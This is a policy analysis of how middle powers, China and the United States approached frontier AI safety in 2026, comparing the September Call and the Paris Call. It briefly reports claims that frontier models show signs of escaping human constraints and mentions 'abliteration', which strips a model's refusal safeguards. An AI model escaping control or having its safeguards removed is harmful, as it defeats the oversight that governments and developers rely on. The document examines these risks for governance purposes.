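The approach would fail if middle powers didn't pass such rules, or if companies responded with extra paperwork and left their models unchanged. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines whether such rules exist in the laws, guidance, strategies and draft legislation of places with no frontier developer, including the EU. It covers provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had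 provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. These figures date from July 2026 and could change, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

Franklin also proposes high-level practical talks that include both the United States and China. Governments would agree on how to prepare for and respond to AI incidents, and look for early signs that risks were becoming unacceptably high. Trust, and therefore the rift, matters most to this part of his argument. The idea predates his proposal. In 2024 Singer drew on a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists to recommend that Britain and China consider emergency-preparedness agreements and fund independent research on verification.

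In a much less hopeful report published in March, Chatham House (2026) describes international coordination on AI as close to impossible under present conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first while middle powers struggle with a widening gap in capacity. It advises governments to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and to plan how to push for coordination afterwards. A working incident channel, set up before any such crisis, would be evidence against that view. If a serious incident occurred and nobody used the channel, that would weaken the case for Franklin's hopes.

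### A gap in leadership

Another argument for middle-power leadership is that somebody has to do the work the United States has dropped. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, writes that both superpowers have chosen self-interest over cooperation, so building international safety frameworks falls to a "reluctant coalition" of European countries, Australia, Canada and Japan. He suggests CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as one model. Governments would sign a treaty, pool money and facilities, and jointly oversee high-risk technology. At a workshop hosted by the Canadian business school Ivey, Marc Rotenberg likewise said that American withdrawal had left a vacuum that Canada, Australia and EU members could fill.

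None of this requires a rift, since an American government on excellent terms with Europe could still lose interest in AI safety. Capri assumes that the old alliances will hold and expects them, along with distrust of Beijing, to make middle powers work with Silicon Valley first, while Franklin hopes for nearly the opposite.

The argument would be weaker if the United States had not really withdrawn from international AI safety cooperation. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* points out that Washington stayed in the International Network and told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. California and New York have also passed transparency laws covering developers' safety practices. The fund advises Europeans to propose joint work on catastrophic risk or cybersecurity and to avoid the term "AI safety", which has become politically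 contentious in the United States. But much of this American activity is domestic, so it only partly answers the complaint that nobody is leading internationally.

Middle powers can fill the gap without replacing the United States. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) says that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board.

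### A reason to organise

Dependence on American AI gives allies a more selfish reason to cooperate. After the June cut-off, Winter-Levy said foreign governments feared missing the benefits of advanced AI while still suffering its harms. Brookings wants middle powers to pool what they can't afford separately, including major training runs, computing power and testing, so that dependence does not become "subordination". By October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) said other middle powers were increasingly recognising the need to cooperate.

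This argument depends only partly on the rift. Allies relied on American technology long before 2025, and Washington might restrict a dangerous model even if relations were good. The rift makes allies take that possibility more seriously.

If the argument is right, frightened governments are likely to bargain together. Separate deals with Washington would be evidence against it, and Britain moved towards one in June when it sought its own exemption. American pressure could encourage more such deals. According to Brookings, Washington might attach conditions to chip licences or use security relationships to discourage a middle-power coalition. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the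 department would send the letter. Its immediate target was China's new AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover an initiative made up only of middle powers.

Gideon Rachman doubts the wider middle-power project. He writes in The Straits Times (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, their dependence gives them a reason to organise but leaves them without the means to do so.

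Even if middle powers formed a coalition, they might put access ahead of safety, as much of the European response to the June cut-off did. Spending heavily on shared data centres and hardly anything on shared testing would be a bad sign.

### Neutral testers and inspectors

States outside the race might also be useful as inspectors. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want a rival's inspectors to see its models. A third country could test systems or check data centres and report only whether the rules had been followed.

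Some technical obstacles may be temporary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checks on AI development in data centres appear possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run checks without exposing private information.

Finding an inspector whom everyone trusts could be harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) agrees that a trusted third party would be ideal, but says it would be extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would accept. It instead proposes mechanisms inside AI chips to do the inspector's job. If these worked and both powers accepted them, the powers would have much less need for a neutral state.

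Switzerland or Singapore could offer this service even without a transatlantic rift. For Britain, a NATO member with close intelligence ties to Washington, the rift might help in Beijing, but only if Britain kept American trust. The idea would fail for any country that either superpower refused to let in. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that they might refuse because a government that sees advanced AI as a military resource has reason to keep it from third parties as well as from its rival.

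### Who holds these views

In June 2026, the week of the G7 summit at Évian, people from government-associated AI policy organisations met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the *International AI Safety Report*. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, speakers and guests thought that middle powers could create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and that Canada needed a coalition to gain leverage. The adviser also complained that Carney's Davos speech had led to little.

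Another participant, who had recently visited California, said that people working on frontier models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This account is second-hand, and the meeting's rules kept the speaker anonymous. That same week, however, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly asked for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. The meeting therefore shows support among policy specialists, but it does not show that governments or AI companies shared their plan.

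Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Its call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with a deadline of 23 October 2026, covers countries such as the UK, Japan, Switzerland and Singapore, as well as the EU. The foundation suggests that they could act as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers, and argues that reliable access to frontier AI could become essential to their economies and security.

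Bengio and Leicht are two of the call's six advisers. Leicht thinks that middle powers cannot steer AI development in the United States or China, and that safety advocates in middle powers should work on protecting their own countries from misuse and economic disruption.

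## Would China and the United States respond to middle-power leadership?

Franklin's plan works only if China takes middle powers seriously enough to accept safety measures and Americans then care that it did. China has already responded to one middle-power initiative, Britain's Bletchley summit. But in 2026 it began discussing AI risks directly with the Trump administration, and American safety measures that year resulted more from domestic events than from foreign agreements.

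### China's AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the obvious Chinese partner for Western safety institutes. It was launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it works quite differently, because its main job is to represent China in international discussions and it does not test models itself. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

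Several of its members do test models. Some tests check for outputs that the government thinks would harm China's image, while others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

CnAISDA's well-connected leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. They credibly claim to have the government's support, but their exact relationship to it is uncertain. A foreign institute could therefore reach an understanding with the association without knowing whether any Chinese developer would have to follow it.

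The association's origins are some of the best evidence that China responds to middle powers. According to Singer and colleagues, the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. After Britain and the United States set up their institutes, Chinese experts with international contacts created a body that could communicate with them, although no treaty required it.

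The same study suggests that the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth remained its immediate priority. That motive would matter less if taking part changed how Chinese companies tested their models, but as of June 2025 it had not led to rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

### The action plan and WAICO

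China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern development, such as building data centres, sharing open-source software and helping poorer countries use AI. It also calls for risk assessment, testing and the exchange of information about threats. The plan sets out what China would like governments to do and is not binding.

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO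 for Global AI Cooperation* that eight more countries joined soon afterwards and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. WAICO had not settled its leadership or governance when SESEC published this report.

WAICO focuses mostly on access to AI and common technical standards. According to RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO's aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but the listed functions do not include testing frontier models or reporting incidents. In a *People's Daily* article, Chen Zhimin (2026) says that WAICO will turn occasional meetings into lasting cooperation, including on governance rules and joint research. It could take up frontier safety later, but its founders have not designed it mainly for that.

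This matters to Europeans because WAICO might sideline CnAISDA. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If that happens, European institutes would lose a counterpart focused on catastrophic risks and gain a much larger forum with many other priorities. This is only one commentator's forecast, and China could use both bodies.

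### A warning about loss of control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop goals that differ from what humans intended and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in an extract on 27 November.

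According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also fits what Chinese leaders had been saying. In July, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In September, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

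The essay shows that the party leadership is willing to have its own journal discuss loss of control as a serious danger. It contains no rules for Chinese developers, and the warning is only a small part of it. Much of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries and unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

*Qiushi*'s proposals are also much milder than its warning. Because broad agreement is unlikely soon, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these might build trust, but it would do little by itself to stop a frontier model from escaping control.

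Common rules on how to report software flaws and when to disclose them may be a more useful place to start. According to the essay, countries have no such rules, and when flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, incompatible national rules delayed the response. A middle power could work on common rules with China without controlling a frontier model, although details of an unrepaired flaw would be sensitive.

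### What China and Europe mean by "safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials use it for a wide range of concerns. Europeans share some of them. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Xi wants AI to remain under human control. Both sides also worry about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. A test of whether a model helps a user make a chemical weapon could be equally useful to a British institute and a Chinese one.

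The greatest disagreement is over political content. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A model that accurately described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could therefore fail a Chinese safety test, while a European tester might see a refusal to answer as censorship. A single safety score that combined Chinese and European tests could reward both protection against weapons and obedience to the Chinese Communist Party.

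Surveillance raises a similar problem. The AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and largely prevents police from identifying people in public by their faces in real time. Chinese authorities use facial recognition extensively for policing. Work on detecting threats could help protect a power grid or help a government track its critics, so a European institute would need to know who would use its methods and for what.

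The disagreement also covers who should set the rules. *Qiushi* contrasts American and European ideas based on individual rights with what it calls developing countries' emphasis on the right to develop and on balancing individual and public interests. It calls for states to choose how they regulate AI. Europeans could accept this for many uses of AI, but a country that allowed unsafe frontier development could endanger its neighbours.

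Despite these differences, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024, and China has since taken part in the Paris summit and the second *International AI Safety Report*. These contacts gave Chinese experts a place in European-led discussions and produced shared texts, but they did not create a joint testing programme or an incident channel like the one Beijing later agreed with Washington.

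### What rivals can safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Bengio and Singer, 2025) examines which kinds of research rivals could cooperate on at acceptable risk. It distinguishes coordination, in which states agree on common goals but pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. A joint ministerial statement is coordination, while the joint testing by the American and British institutes was collaboration.

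According to the study, working with a rival could backfire in several ways. Safety research might make AI more capable everywhere. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers can make it both better behaved and more useful. Cooperation might also help one rival catch up, reveal national secrets or give someone a chance to cause harm, such as by hiding a weakness in jointly built software.

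Tests for dangerous abilities are hard to share, because a good test of whether AI can help with a biological attack may contain information about how to carry one out. Sharing them with China would be especially risky for Britain, because its AI Security Institute depends on American companies for early access to models. If those companies or the US government thought that British tests were reaching China, Britain could lose that access.

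Bucknall and colleagues find two areas more suitable. The first is research on verifying agreements. Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests. The second is shared protocols, which could cover how to run a test without revealing the results for any particular model.

A leading country can sometimes benefit from giving away safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A method that stops AI models from copying themselves without permission might likewise be worth sharing if it revealed little about how to build a better model.

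This suggests a more relevant programme than the one in *Qiushi*. European and Chinese institutes could begin with test procedures and research on verification, and leave detailed results about weapons or cyberattacks until they trusted each other more. But the study assesses the risks of cooperation and does not rank its benefits. A protocol might be safe to share and still make little difference if neither government required companies to use it.

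### The direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China tried official talks on AI under President Biden. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The wider dialogue then lapsed.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart their governments' dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a Chinese spokesman as saying that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on development and governance. The announcement gave no agenda.

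After the September summit in Washington, the White House said that the two governments had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and would create a channel for incidents. It also said that both sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese version of the announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but still calls the technology AI.

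*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither country explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the summit's new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

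On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would share good practice for testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents involving the most powerful systems, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. He made no commitment to slow development. Trump said in an interview the same week that he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the United States behind China.

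The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A person who approves hundreds of targets an hour is involved in each decision but may have little control over it.

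### Do the talks still leave room for middle powers?

The talks may show that middle powers are not needed as go-betweens. Incident alerts and shared testing practices are much of what Franklin hoped middle powers would help arrange, and the United States and China agreed to both without them. The two governments also have far more authority over the leading developers than the UK or the EU does. China's willingness to settle such questions with the United States is evidence against the idea that it needs a more trusted Western partner.

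Researchers do not need an intermediary either. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. Tsinghua University's security studies centre has also held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the American think tank Brookings since 2019 (Tsinghua CISS, 2026).

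The other reading is that the US-China talks are too limited to replace middle powers. The two governments have announced a channel but have not published any rule on when to use it. Their last official dialogue lapsed, and this one could too if they quarrel over Taiwan or chips. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and the UK could host backchannels for an AI cyber crisis, and considers this especially important if the US-China meetings stall.

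A bilateral channel also leaves out other countries. *Qiushi* describes AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems in 2026, with origins in several countries. If the next attack used an American model, passed through servers in Europe and hit a hospital in Africa, a call between Washington and Beijing would not warn most of the people who needed to act. Middle powers could press for alerts to reach them as well.

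The second reading is more convincing about practical work than about mediation. Middle powers could draft a definition of a serious incident, test the procedures in an exercise and keep a backup communication channel ready. Singapore showed that it can bring the right people together in April 2025, when it hosted American and Chinese researchers who helped draw up a list of shared priorities for safety research. But a host cannot make governments willing to accept limits, and if Trump rejects them because he fears losing to China, holding the meeting in Geneva will not change his mind.

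If China and the United States publish clear thresholds, use the channel during an incident and pass warnings to other countries, they will need little help. If the dialogue keeps meeting without agreeing on such details, or stops again, outsiders who can draft texts and host talks will be more useful. As of early December 2026, the channel was too new for its record to show which reading is right.

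### Do foreign agreements change American policy?

Foreign initiatives have influenced American policy when the president was sympathetic. The Biden administration signed a major executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit began in November 2023, and announced its AI safety institute during the summit. The administration had its own reasons for both, but the summit gave it a deadline and an audience. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his administration later renamed the institute, dropping "safety" from its title.

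The June 2026 order on pre-release testing had a more immediate domestic cause, the alarm over Mythos. American companies also influenced its terms. Chatham House reports that some lobbied against an earlier version, which would have given the government more than the 30 days in the final order.

Trump signed the order less than three weeks after the Beijing summit, so the talks may have made officials more attentive to the subject. But Trump and Xi had announced only a dialogue in Beijing, with no commitment to test anything. Domestic policy may even have influenced the diplomacy, since a policy is easier to discuss with a rival once it exists at home. By November, Bessent was offering to exchange testing practices with China, five months after Washington had asked its own companies for early access.

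Domestic pressure was also growing before the September agreement. ChinaTechNews describes weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None had become law, and only one, a discussion draft, had a Republican backer. Disagreement between the American parties is therefore a more immediate obstacle than disagreement with Europe or China.

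Some states have gone further than Congress. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The states passed these laws while the federal government was resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

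Two middle powers, Britain and South Korea, hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, where leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. California later made a similar practice a legal duty, and its law requires developers to explain how they take international standards into account. Foreign agreements can thus influence American law through company practice and technical standards, even without the president's endorsement.

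Less evidence suggests that Chinese rules could move American policy. Trump told his interviewer that China has no restrictions of the kind he opposes. China does have binding rules on generative AI, but many of them concern content, and they have evidently not reassured him. A rule requiring Chinese developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, with results that outsiders could check, would be a much better test of Franklin's hope, but the 2026 talks have not produced one.

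## What have middle powers agreed so far?

Middle powers produced two joint texts on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Twenty states and the president of the European Commission signed the first in September. Nine states and nine AI companies signed the second in November. Neither is a treaty or sets a penalty for ignoring it. They show how much these governments, without American support, will ask of developers, and how much some developers will promise. Middle powers have also run summits on military AI since 2023, but support for the summit text fell sharply at the latest one.

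### The September Call

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal for tighter control of the most advanced AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) briefly describes the danger and then makes three demands.

Stubb and Støre asked for oversight at a time when the leading AI developers said they wanted it too. *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (AFP, 2026) describes the furore after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on developers to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker,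 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but didn't help work out the details.

The leaders first demand that companies develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment. They also want qualified independent evaluators to assess the models, with enough access to judge the risks. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a call for binding safety measures. But the leaders address the demand to companies, and none promises to pass a law, although only governments can make testing mandatory. Many signatories outside the EU would probably need new legislation to do what the Call describes.

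The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The Call also says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. Many poorer countries worry about that gap, and this wording may have made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

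The third and most ambitious demand is that UN members build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. One such threshold might be the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. This is the closest either of the autumn's texts comes to binding limits. But the Call doesn't define any thresholds or specify what states would do after meeting.

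### Who signed it

The Finnish list shows signatures from twenty states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It has 22 signatures in total because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) also counts twenty states. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 states plus the Commission, probably because Finland was counted twice.

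The UK was not among them, and Stanciuc also lists the United States, China, France, Japan and India as missing. The Call remained open for other leaders to endorse. Britain's absence is a little surprising, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency. He may have wanted to keep his options open for that agreement, though this is a guess. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in a headline. France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject.

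The signatories are geographically diverse but include few of the middle powers strongest in AI. Canada and Germany signed, but Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not. Eight of the EU's 27 members signed, and von der Leyen's signature could not commit the other nineteen to a foreign policy position. The Commission could still use its own powers under the AI Act to pursue much of what the signatories ask of companies in the Call.

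### The Security Council meeting

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. On that view, AI is a matter of international security and so falls within the Council's remit.

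The speakers included Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, said "The dangers are real and imminent," according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman told the Council that companies in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them.

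Their proposals overlapped most on AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about new threats. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building systems to evaluate and verify what frontier models can do.

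Bengio went further than either executive and called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would require developers to get official permission, whereas a reporting system would only require them to tell someone when something went wrong. None of the autumn's joint texts includes licensing.

The United States opposed anything like a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In a speech to the General Assembly the day before, President Trump had dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation found that China took the opposite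 position in the Council. Both countries are permanent members and can veto any resolution, so the Council cannot impose rules on frontier AI unless the United States agrees.

The American position had changed little in a year. In September 2025, Kratsios had told an earlier Council meeting, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In his 2026 statement, he at least accepted that dialogue could continue. That same week, the United States and China announced their own dialogue and incident channel, which suggests that Washington objected more to international institutions than to discussing the danger.

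### Carney's "technology stability" body

Mark Carney has proposed an international body for "technology stability". The phrase recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2007–08 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its standards are not legally binding, and members apply them through their own laws.

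A technology body modelled on the Financial Stability Board could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, or on how to test for a dangerous ability, without waiting for a treaty. Its standards would help only if the countries with frontier developers applied them. The United States has been a member of the Financial Stability Board from the start, and a technology body without it would cover few of the most important companies.

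The September Call, which Carney signed, leaves room for such a body but doesn't name it. The signatories of the November text committed to even less. They recognised only the value of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part, many by video, including Altman, Amodei and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Élysée published *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that evening. It presents the new text as building on the Seoul summit's company commitments, the G7 meeting at Évian, the Security Council meeting and the September Call.

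The lists of signatories differ here too. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK as signatories. It lists nine companies to Stanciuc's ten, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable, since it comes from a government that signed. Late signatures could explain the three extra states, but not Sakana's absence.

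Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI. The United States did not sign, although Bessent attended. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Governments, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. This commitment is firm but has no date. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. These commitments are fairly firm too, but the text leaves open who decides what is sensitive and what the repository will contain. The signatories recognise that the International Network can help make results comparable, but this gives the network no new powers or money.

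The most strongly worded promise is to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, under official oversight and with independent evaluation. But these are the standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and Congress has not passed a law setting safety standards for frontier models. The promise could become important if Congress passed one. Until then, its effect depends on American states and on the governments of other countries where these companies do business.

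Governments "recognize the need" for liability laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The idea resembles the international liability framework that Franklin proposed, but the governments do not commit to creating one.

**Disclosure and outside testing.** Developers firmly commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording would not clearly have obliged Anthropic to let Britain's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

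Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is the most concrete promise in the text, but it cannot cover copies of an openly available model that others have already downloaded. The text also doesn't specify when a developer must use the mechanism, so a company could build one and still decide for itself whether an incident was serious enough to use it.

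**Safeguards and internal oversight.** Developers only acknowledge the risk from models whose safeguards users have removed, for example through "abliteration", a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also recognise the importance of monitoring new abilities and protecting researchers who report problems inside the company. They commit to "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, which is a promise of effort more than of a result.

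**Incident alerts.** All the signatories say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning, and they call rapid alert systems essential. They are much more cautious on the details, where they "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They do not set a reporting deadline, or say which incidents a company must report and to whom.

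**Whistleblowers.** The firmest commitment governments make about their own actions is to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

Each signatory can keep most of the firm promises on its own, apart from the common framework and the shared publication of results. A company can build a shutdown mechanism without consulting anyone, and a government can protect whistleblowers under its own law. The wording is weaker on alerts between countries, which need the most cooperation.

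### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories did not agree on any shared risk limits. Such a limit might require every developer to stop at a certain level of dangerous ability until it had stronger safeguards. Without one, each company can still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

CeSIA's criticism describes the text fairly, and no signatory appears to have answered it directly. Macron gave a more favourable account on the day of the meeting, writing that he had obtained commitments from everyone on better independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. He described the subjects accurately but made the commitments on evaluation and alerts sound firmer than they are.

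A better defence of the Call is that California's law later echoed the Seoul commitments. The Paris signatories could likewise turn the disclosure and shutdown promises into law, and the companies would find it awkward to oppose rules they had already accepted in principle. The Call does not commit any government to do so, so its value depends largely on what Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the others do next.

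### The two texts compared

| | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| States that signed | 20 | 9 |
| Other signatories | President of the European Commission | Nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Notable absences | United States, China, UK, France, Japan, India | United States, China, Germany, India, Google, Meta |
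| Duties for companies | Mandatory testing before deployment; independent evaluation with sufficient access | Disclosure of abilities and risks; shutdown mechanisms; independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Duties for governments | Coordinate standards; share reports of serious incidents | Help build a common evaluation framework; offer channels for whistleblowers |
| New international body | Explore creating one | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help |
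| Deadlines | None | None |
| Enforcement | None | None of its own; relies on national authorities |

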